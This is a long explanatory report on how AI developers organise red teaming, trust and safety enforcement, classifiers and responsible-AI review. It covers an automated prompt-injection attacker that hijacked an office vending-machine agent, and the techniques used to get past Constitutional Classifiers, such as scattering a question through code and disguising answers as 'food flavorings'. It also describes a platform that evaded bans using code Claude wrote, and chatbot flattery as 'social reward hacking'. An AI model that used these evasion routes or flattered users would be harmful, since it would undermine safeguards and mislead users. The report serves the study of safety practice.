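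A Frontier Red Team study from early 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues), shows how an evaluation can turn into an open-ended search. Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly solved a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known security flaws, so the team built a harder test from old flaws in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. The next model, Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of them, but it might have seen some in its training data. The researchers therefore asked it to find new flaws in the current version of Firefox.

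Claude reported its first vulnerability in Firefox after twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted it, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Over two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

The team submitted 112 reports in total, and the other 90 or so were about ordinary crashes and logic errors, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla had asked for all the findings in bulk, including ones the team hadn't checked, so these figures don't quite give a false-alarm rate.

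The researchers also tested whether Claude could turn the flaws into working attacks. After several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, it had succeeded with two of the flaws, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. The researchers concluded that Claude was much better at finding flaws than exploiting them, but doubted the gap would last. Within six months, OpenAI's Astra had built an attack that escaped a well-defended browser's protections.

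Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla later fixed 271 vulnerabilities it found while testing a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. By then, fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. Open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic plausibly explains that many reports were recent, some patches go unannounced, and volunteer maintainers are overwhelmed. But Schneier is right that outsiders couldn't check most of the data. The Firefox results are stronger evidence because Mozilla assessed the flaws itself.

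### Does red teaming mainly provide reassurance?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed industry cases and research and found that it was unclear what AI red teaming meant or what role it should play in regulation. The paper argued that red teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them.

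*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. It found that most red teaming of generative AI consists of prompting a finished system to see what goes wrong. Red teams in other fields also examine the organisation that built the system, because routine practices often contribute to accidents. The public can test AI systems but has no role in shaping them during development. The word "attack" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a crime or just a difficult question.

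Majumdar and colleagues add that red teaming becomes a performance if nobody tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks the fixes. They would start red teaming before development, by asking whether a problem needs AI at all. Their criticism isn't fully independent of the Data & Society report, because the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance was involved in both.

Practitioners accept some of this criticism. Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that testing a model alone is too narrow, and their team attacks whole products. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming is "not a panacea" and needs thresholds set by outsiders, along with accountability for the risks it uncovers. They also argue that turning findings into repeatable tests gives an exercise lasting value.

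These replies address the complaint about narrow testing better than the one about reassurance. A company can report 350 exercises without revealing how many serious problems it found or left unfixed. Readers can learn more from a system card that describes a specific failure and what the company changed.

### When a model does the attacking

People can't write enough attacks to train a model to resist them. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to write attacks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

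OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model, GPT-Red, together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

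In scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red teamers. It also took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had trained the model against GPT-Red, so the figure may not predict how well it would resist a different attacker. OpenAI still uses human and outside red teams.

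Other companies are automating red teaming too. A Gemini team at Google constantly attacks Gemini, according to Google's *Responsibility & Safety* page. To test Google's Chrome browser agent, security researchers write varied attacks and language models expand on them. Microsoft's red team has moved from fully manual testing to using PyRIT for much of the repetitive work.

Automation changes whom the companies need to hire. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming* describes someone who builds systems that search continuously for failures. Specialists in cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks help choose the targets, and the team that builds classifiers uses the successful attacks as training data. Few of these people would spend their days writing prompts, and automation could also spare staff from reading large amounts of disturbing material.

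Someone still has to judge the results. Microsoft's team found that language models can recognise hate speech in an answer but are less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science, so the team relies on human experts in those fields. Ahmad and colleagues expect judging answers to get harder as models improve, because people will need more knowledge to tell whether an answer is dangerous. Companies may need fewer people to write attacks but have more trouble finding experts to judge the answers.

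## What do trust and safety teams do at an AI developer?

Trust and safety teams decide what people may use a model for, look for users who break the rules, and stop them. Online marketplaces and social networks had such teams long before chatbots existed, to deal with fraud, harassment and illegal images. AI developers adopted many of their methods, including published rules, automatic filters, account bans and appeals. Some of the laws for online platforms also apply to AI developers. For example, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers features of Claude.ai that fall under the EU's law on online platforms.

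Trust and safety teams at an AI developer have to find most violations themselves. On a social network, other people see a post and some of them complain, but a chatbot usually answers in private, and a person who asked for something forbidden is unlikely to report getting it. However, an AI developer can act earlier than a social network can, because its model writes the content rather than its users. It can train the model to refuse or cut off an answer halfway through. For child safety, Tech Coalition's *Transparency Reporting for Generative AI* points to principles that start with how a company builds and trains the model.

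### From a rule to a ban

At Anthropic, the Safeguards organisation does most of this work. It maintains the company's usage policy and builds the systems that enforce it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes how Safeguards staff work with outside experts to test Claude on topics from the policy. Anthropic then applies the rules by training Claude to refuse some requests and by using classifiers outside the model to check the conversation.

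Enforcement starts with signs that someone may be misusing a model. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which works with the Safeguards team, gets leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have looked for changes that help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread and evade the immune system. Although such research can lead to better vaccines and the classifier had blocked all the exchanges, Anthropic investigated, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

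The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service that doesn't retain conversations, which hid their content. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network, and told governments and the other AI companies affected.

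The operator returned within days. The platform then began using more permissive models for biology prompts that Claude would have refused. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described the task as reducing excessive refusals.

After several cases involving rockets, drones and other conventional weapons, Anthropic launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development. But the chikungunya case suggests that a ban often delays a determined user by only a few days. Sharing information with other companies matters more when an operator can switch models automatically.

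### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-known classifiers came from research on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer nearly every dangerous question in some field. A novice trying to make a chemical weapon would need many correct and detailed answers, so a jailbreak that works once is much less useful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built their defence in four steps:

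1. They wrote a constitution, a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. (It is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character.) Purifying restricted chemicals was on the harmful list, and explaining high-school chemistry was on the harmless one.
2. A model with no training in refusal wrote questions and answers for each category.
3. Language models translated and paraphrased these examples, and disguised them with known and newly invented jailbreaks.
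4. The researchers trained two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

When a new threat appears, staff can change the list and generate new training data, without having to collect real examples of the harm.

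The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could answer ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One person seemed to succeed, but had benefited from a fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

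The early version also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

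After publishing this paper, Anthropic announced the Safeguards Research Team. Nine of the team's first ten members had co-written the paper. The team expected to learn quickly whether its methods worked in the product by working closely with the rest of Safeguards. NDTV reported that Mrinank Sharma, the team's first leader, resigned in February 2026, citing conflicts over values.

By then the researchers had found two weaknesses in their first design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking computer program and have Claude reassemble them. The attacker could also have Claude disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the classifier checking the answer did not flag it.

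*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the earlier design's two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. Attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate for the earlier design, which had 13 in 695,000. But the new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

To save money, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it, at about a third of the cost. The small one reads everything and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost of the pair is:

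⅓ + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43

The small classifier can have a low threshold for flagging, because a false alarm at this stage only leads to a second check. In the final version, a probe does the first check using almost no extra compute.

The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where it ran in the background. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that drew out answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is strong evidence that it can stop amateurs, but weaker evidence that it can stop well-equipped experts, who did find universal jailbreaks for the previous version using automated tools and a lot of effort.

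### False alarms and missed cases

A false positive is harmless content that a classifier flags, and a false negative is dangerous content that it misses. If dangerous content is rare, even a very accurate classifier will flag mostly harmless content.

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model, and 100 are real attempts to get help with a weapon. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. These rates are close to Anthropic's published results for different versions of its classifiers, but the number of dangerous conversations is made up.

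| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless conversations (9,999,900) | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one in 2,000 harmless conversations, but fewer than 2% of the roughly 5,095 conversations it flags are dangerous. A person would need more than 400 hours to read them all at five minutes each. If the false-positive rate were 0.38%, the classifier would raise about 38,000 false alarms.

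The company can lower the threshold to catch some of the five it missed, but it will then flag more harmless conversations. It can also choose a milder response, such as blocking one answer, which annoys a customer if the flag was wrong. Closing an account by mistake may stop someone's work, so a single flag is poor grounds for a ban, and investigators look at the account's behaviour over time. This also helps with false negatives, because some of the weapons developers Anthropic caught had split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose of the work.

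Anthropic made this trade-off when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a very broad biology classifier, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how staff then rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, with advice from internal and external experts.

In September, Anthropic announced that its classifiers would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often on cybersecurity. The founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different models told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). These figures indicate how much the classifiers had been interrupting people, but not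 whether the new versions miss more dangerous requests.

When a request is blocked, a less capable Claude model may answer it instead. Anthropic normally doesn't charge for a request that it blocks before Claude starts to answer, but it does charge in biology and two other categories, to discourage coordinated attacks on the classifiers. It chose the categories with the fewest false positives, but a biologist whose harmless question sets off the classifier is still charged.

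### What the enforcement figures show

Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

This doesn't mean that misuse rose more than sixteenfold. The 2025 page mentioned only violations of the usage policy, while the 2026 page also lists violations of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries may use Claude. One operator can also open many accounts. Anthropic gives a single total for bans of all these kinds, so readers can't tell how many involved anything dangerous.

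The appeals are more informative. Anthropic (2025) published the earliest figures in the table and later added those for the second half of 2025.

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

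Most banned users never appeal, so the last column doesn't show the share of all bans that were mistaken. But the jump in 2026 suggests that Anthropic's enforcement became less precise as it grew, or that its reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes.

AI companies also report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that passes reports to the police. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. This method can't recognise new images, so Anthropic has added a classifier for unknown material, which led to 2,018 reports. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or other dangers to a child.

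Most of these reports are about files that users uploaded, so this part of the job is much the same as it is at a social media company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a much higher total of 126,597 reports for the same six months. But ChatGPT has many more users than Claude, and OpenAI says that several reports may concern the same person or file, so the totals are a poor guide to which company's product is safer for children.

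### Investigations at OpenAI and enforcement at Google

OpenAI divided up its trust and safety group in 2023, and its Intelligence and Investigations team now investigates abuse. Since early 2024, the company has published reports on the operations it disrupts. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include romance scams and several covert influence operations, one of them Chinese.

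OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that criminals and propagandists mostly combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different parts of the job. An earlier report with the same title (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video-making models, apparently those of other companies. OpenAI's investigators could see only the prompts, while a moderator at a social network could see the finished video and how far it spread.

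Anthropic's September report covers a wider range of harms, from scams and surveillance to biology and weapons. Its most detailed case involves suspected Russian spies who targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They used AI agents to check whether security products had detected their malware, and to rewrite the malware until it was no longer detected. The report's cases are Anthropic's most notable ones, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

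Google has a Prohibited Use Policy and separate content rules on subjects such as child safety and medical information. Automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse of its consumer products after launch. Google also learns from users' feedback, its logs and what people post on social media. It releases products in stages to allow time for safety work in different languages and regions.

Google differs most in how it presents the work. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed accounts of particular attackers, while Google's annual AI report describes enforcement as one step in a process that also includes research, testing and launch reviews. Detailed accounts give other companies something to look for on their own systems.

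### Users in distress and children

Trust and safety teams have also taken on harms where the user is at risk. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts usually hasn't broken a rule, and a ban could cut them off when they need help. The company has to detect the danger and respond well in a conversation that nobody else can see.

In its reporting on user safety, Anthropic lists its protocol for suicide and self-harm on the same page as its ban figures. But trust and safety staff can't do this work alone. The people who write and train the model's behaviour decide how it should answer, and red teams and alignment researchers test those answers.

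Google applies stricter protections to users under 18. It also funds outside research on how AI affects teenagers, and works with the Wellcome Trust, a large charity, on AI for treating anxiety, depression and psychosis. The last two efforts may eventually improve the product, but they are closer to responsible-AI research than to enforcement.

OpenAI developed and published a child safety blueprint with input from NCMEC and an alliance of state attorneys general. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* links its timing to a rise in AI-generated abuse images and to lawsuits accusing OpenAI's product of psychologically manipulating people. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, received more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first half of 2025, up 14%.

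To protect children, investigators can count illegal images and report them to the authorities. It is much harder to measure whether a chatbot is leaving a lonely teenager worse off, because the harm may build up over months of conversations that each seem harmless.

### Where enforcement meets frontier risk

Frontier-risk assessors decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need special protection, and trust and safety staff run much of that protection. Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers to meet commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The classifiers guard against people using its models to make biological and chemical weapons, a risk the company also tests for before release.

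Investigators also pass information back to the teams that test models. A capability test shows what a model could do but not whether anyone would use it that way, while investigators can find people who are trying. By the time Anthropic published its cases on conventional weapons, its Frontier Red Team had developed new tests of whether models can locate people from fragments of information or design drones that hit moving targets.

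The Frontier Red Team's website also has an analysis of how banned users carried out cyberattacks, in which Anthropic recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity. The analysis covered 832 accounts over a year, and about two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

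Anthropic's biology cases show what classifiers can do and where they fail. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on newer models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher had to use Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help.

In another case, Claude Opus 5 wrote an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The research aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it escape the immune system. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous, but the classifiers allowed the request. They also allowed most of the work in two toxin projects, because Anthropic designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and the people on these projects were scientists studying new molecules.

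Anthropic does not accuse any of these scientists of meaning harm. The company wrote in its threat report that it couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate and had chosen to be cautious, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

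The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably judge a skilled user's intentions, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. OpenAI already has a similar arrangement for cyber defenders. Instead of assessing conversations, staff must make the difficult decision of which customers to trust, based on who a scientist is and whom they work for. This could exclude legitimate researchers who lack a well-known employer, and the chikungunya platform shows that some users will work hard to hide who they are.

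## What do responsible-AI, societal-impact and policy groups do?

Responsible-AI staff check products against the company's principles. They look for ways a product can treat people unfairly, expose their private data or make them worse off even when everyone uses it as intended. Trust and safety staff, by contrast, mostly deal with people who misuse a product.

Companies often group this work with societal-impact research and government relations under a label such as "responsibility" or "policy". Societal-impact researchers study how AI is affecting work, politics and relationships. Government-relations staff explain the company's views to legislators and try to influence the law.

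For a chatbot that teenagers talk to for company, responsible-AI reviewers would decide what protections it needs before launch. Societal-impact researchers would study how it affects the teenagers over time, and government-relations staff would respond to a bill that restricts such chatbots. These jobs can conflict, because the researchers may find evidence that supports a bill their colleagues oppose.

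### Three meanings of "policy"

A person who works on "policy" at an AI company may never speak to a government. The word has three meanings, which the same chatbot can illustrate:

| Meaning | Who has to follow it? | A question about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Companies, once a proposal becomes law | Should the state require age checks? |
| Usage policy | Customers and other users | May a business build a companion for teenagers on the company's model? |
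| Model-behaviour policy | The model, through its training and instructions | What should the model say to a user who wants to stop seeing friends? |

Anthropic's Public Policy team works on subjects including export controls, model transparency and the effect of AI on household energy bills. Its head, Sarah Heck, used to work at the White House National Security Council. Trust and safety teams usually handle usage policies, and OpenAI's Model Policy team writes rules for how the company's models answer.

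Companies also help write the laws they will have to follow. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that as American states moved to regulate chatbots, technology companies tried to word the safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

Titles are a poor guide to which meaning of "policy" applies. Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy is an internal rule about how its consumer products treat people who seek emotional support or personal advice. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), staff apply it using classifiers, age limits, parental controls and prepared responses to talk of self-harm. Anthropic has advertised Frontier Red Team positions in its Policy organisation, so a job there could involve hacking.

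### Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft describes its product reviews in unusual detail. Its Office of Responsible AI turns six broad principles, including fairness and accountability, into the Responsible AI Standard, a set of rules that product teams must follow. Chief Responsible AI Officer Natasha Crampton leads the work.

Microsoft published the second version of the Standard, which has 17 goals, in June 2022 and explained how past failures had shaped it (Microsoft, 2022). A 2020 academic study had found that speech recognition from several technology companies made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft concluded that its testing had not covered enough varieties of speech, and consulted a sociolinguist.

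Another goal requires a system to be "fit for purpose", meaning that it must solve the problem it was designed for. This can rule out even a product that works smoothly. For example, Microsoft stopped offering open access to software meant to read people's emotions from their faces, partly because scientists don't agree on what emotions are or how faces express them.

Product teams apply the Standard by completing an impact assessment. In Microsoft's template, they explain how the system will solve the problem for each intended use. They list everyone it could affect, with the possible benefits and harms for each. They also consider fairness, the complexity of the task and the role people will have in it.

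The assessment sorts risky uses into three groups, which Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines:

- Restricted uses have specific limits set by the Office of Responsible AI.
- Sensitive uses could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Teams must report these to the office, which can add requirements.
- Unsupported uses are ones that Microsoft can foresee but did not design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

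Under the 2022 version of Microsoft's Standard, teams must check existing systems against the first two definitions at least once a year. This matters because customers may find new uses for a system long after its launch review.

### One sensitive use, from assessment to launch

Microsoft's synthetic-voice service went through this process. It can learn to produce a voice almost identical to the original speaker's. The telephone company AT&T used it to let shoppers talk to Bugs Bunny, and the insurer Progressive used it for Flo, the character in its advertisements.

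A team assessing a synthetic voice service would consider at least the speaker, the business that buys the voice and the people who hear it. Microsoft saw benefits for education, accessibility and entertainment in its service, but also saw that someone could use it to impersonate a speaker and deceive listeners. The service went to a Sensitive Uses review.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how such a review works, using a face-recognition case:

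1. An employee submits the proposed use through a central intake tool.
2. A Responsible AI Champ, an employee who advises colleagues on these matters, gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the team involved.
3. The champ assesses the likely effects on individuals and society, and looks for guidance from similar past cases.
4. If there is no such guidance, or the case needs more expertise, the champ takes it to a working group that specialises in sensitive uses.

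After the synthetic-voice review, Microsoft allowed the service with conditions. It restricted which customers could use the service, defined the acceptable uses in advance, and added technical checks to make sure that the speaker had taken part in creating the voice. Shoppers could still talk to a synthetic Bugs Bunny, for example, but a recording alone was not enough to copy a stranger's voice.

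Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft's responsible-AI staff supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. More than 30% of the sensitive cases involved AI agents. About 30% came from employees who build custom systems for customers, so the reviews cover more than Microsoft's own products.

These totals don't measure how often a review changed anything. A case that ends in a new paragraph of documentation counts as much as one that limits who can buy a product. Nearly 2,500 reviews a year is almost 50 a week, so most probably get much less attention than the synthetic voice did.

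Microsoft redesigned the Standard in 2026. It now has core requirements for all AI systems and extra ones for particular situations, and it covers models, platforms and finished applications. One reason for the redesign is that an agent may combine several models with outside tools and a memory of earlier conversations, and reviewers can approve each part but still miss what the combination will do.

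The same programme updated Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework to cover the risk of losing control of AI. At Microsoft, "responsible AI" therefore includes some work on severe risks as well as fairness and privacy.

### Google DeepMind's responsibility group

The label describes the work even less accurately at Google. In August 2026, Google was about to move DeepMind's responsibility group of about 90 people to its global affairs organisation. The group tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*, credits these details to Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal.

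Weapons testing is frontier-risk assessment, whatever the team doing it is called. Counting only people with "frontier" in their titles would leave this group out of Google's frontier-risk effort, while counting all 90 as responsible-AI staff would overstate the company's responsible-AI work. The two kinds of work also require different experts, since a biologist who can judge a laboratory protocol may know little about emotional dependence.

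Elsewhere in Google, experts review AI products against the company's AI Principles before launch. Google gives the example of Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini use a person's own data. Users choose which sources to connect, can have conversations without personalisation, and can have their activity deleted automatically. When Gemini browses the web for a user in Chrome, it must get confirmation before it buys anything or posts on social media.

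Some DeepMind researchers study AI's broader effects on society. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who joined in 2017, leads research on how artificial general intelligence could affect the economy, politics and social relations. In 2020, he argued that alignment is partly a political problem, because someone has to choose which values a model should follow and people reasonably disagree about them.

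This work can also affect how Google trains its models. Gabriel describes flattery by chatbots as "social reward hacking". For a model that has learned to seek users' approval, praise may be the easiest way to get it, even when honest criticism would help them more. The idea has influenced Gemini's training, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a profile in Chinese. Gabriel's team also developed a framework, which DeepMind staff already use, for judging whether a model balances the interests of the AI system, its user, its developer and society.

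### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic formed the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 by combining the Frontier Red Team with the Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit.

The Institute's main purpose is to tell the public what Anthropic is learning as it builds its models. Its staff include machine-learning engineers, economists and social scientists. Anthropic hired Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, to lead work on AI and the rule of law, and Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, to study how AI could change economic activity itself. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined to connect the economic research to model training,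 and if that works, the research could also change Claude.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025), a Societal Impacts study from before the Institute existed, is a good example of the team's work. It investigated which values Claude expresses in real conversations. Anthropic had published the values it wanted Claude to have, but people ask Claude about situations that nobody at the company has anticipated.

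The researchers sampled 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025. They removed those that were purely factual or otherwise unlikely to involve values, which left 308,210, or about 44%. Claude models identified the values in each remaining conversation so that the researchers didn't have to read private messages. The models found 3,307 different values in Claude's answers, which the researchers sorted into five groups: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal.

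Most of the common values, such as professionalism and clarity, were unsurprising for an assistant. Others depended on the subject. Claude tended to emphasise healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events.

The study also compared Claude's values with those users expressed. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of the conversations. In 6.6% it acknowledged them but offered another perspective, and in 3.0% it strongly resisted them, usually because the user wanted something unethical. The 28.2% figure alone doesn't show whether the support reflects real agreement or a habit of telling people what they want to hear.

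In a few conversations, Claude expressed values such as dominance and amorality, which Anthropic had tried to train out. The researchers thought jailbreaks were the most likely cause, so their method could help trust and safety staff find attacks that the classifiers had missed.

An obvious weakness of the study is that Claude judged its own answers. A model trained to be helpful may be too ready to see helpfulness in an answer. The method also needs many real conversations, so Anthropic can't use it to decide whether to release a new model. It is more useful for checking after release whether training produced the intended character.

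### How much influence do responsible-AI staff have?

Meta's former responsible-AI team, formed in 2019, shows that a company can set up such a group without giving it much power. Business Insider reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other teams before carrying out its plans. Meta broke up the team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the team building generative AI products, according to The Information. Meta said they would continue to work on responsible AI.

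Two interview studies suggest that Meta's problems were common. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Many described companies that acted mainly under pressure from the press or regulators. It was often unclear whose job the work was, so some of it didn't get done. Employers also tended to reward goals that had little to do with fairness, such as revenue, and staff who spent time on fairness could harm their careers.

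The interviewees wanted companies to look for harms before outsiders complained, measure the results and include the work in people's formal duties. They also wanted support from senior leaders. The study did not test whether companies that made these changes caused less harm.

Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed about 25 technology workers and found three main obstacles to ethics work. Product launches took priority over ethics. Companies rewarded progress they could measure, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that staff relied on to learn about products and persuade colleagues. Without formal authority, people who raised concerns often took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

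Both samples are small, and people who agree to such interviews may be more frustrated than their colleagues. Most of the research also took place before general-purpose chatbots became major products. The findings are good evidence of how staff can lose influence, but they only weakly indicate how often this happens at frontier developers today.

Some of the obstacles remain. AI companies now release models quickly, and Google has moved responsible-AI staff more than once since 2024. However, Microsoft's rules address unclear responsibility by requiring teams to report sensitive uses to a named office, so reviewers there don't have to rely only on persuasion.

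Frontier developers may also have created a new inequality among their staff. Someone who tests models for weapons risks can point to a published threshold at which the company must act, but someone who worries that a chatbot makes people dependent on it often has no such threshold, and the evidence may arrive months after launch. The obstacles that Ali and colleagues found would then affect the second person much more, even if both worked in the same group, as they could at Google.

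### Should safety researchers work alongside lobbyists?

One argument for placing these groups together is that governments need reliable facts about AI, and safety researchers have them. A legislator may learn more from someone who has tested a model than from a lobbyist who has read a summary. Researchers may also hear earlier which tests a new law will require. According to Drecksler, Google argues that its responsibility teams will have more influence on safety if they work more closely together.

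Some of the affected staff objected, telling managers that joining global affairs would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Google refused some requests to move to research groups that were staying in DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports a concern that the group would become less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

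Their concern about independence is reasonable. Google has been trying to influence chatbot laws while the group studies how chatbots affect people psychologically. If the researchers found serious harm, they would have to publish it from inside Google, and it could weaken the company's case for an exemption. Google therefore has a motive to delay or soften inconvenient research, though this is not evidence that it has done so.

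The concern about access is strongest for the weapons tests. Testers need to see a model while its developers can still change it, and to know how it has changed since the last test. Google made a similar argument in 2024, when it moved responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind. According to Google's *Building for our AI future*, the move would put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled".

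But safety staff who stay in DeepMind might still work on policy. Tom Lue, a vice president there, oversees legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*. Staff in global affairs can also review products. Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported in 2024 that Google's Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the AI Principles, worked inside global affairs. However, that team lost its leader and Google restructured it.

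Anthropic keeps the Institute and the Public Policy team separate, with different heads. This gives researchers some distance from lobbying, but they still work for a company with strong public opinions. When Anthropic announced the Institute, it predicted that AI would advance dramatically within two years. An economist there who found that AI was changing little would contradict one of the company's core beliefs.

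The two kinds of research probably need different protection. Researchers who test models for weapons risks need guaranteed access to unreleased models and a way to raise concerns with whoever decides on a launch. Researchers who study jobs or loneliness can manage with less access to unfinished models, but they need the freedom to publish results that are awkward for their government-relations colleagues.

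## Which internal councils and committees bring the functions together?

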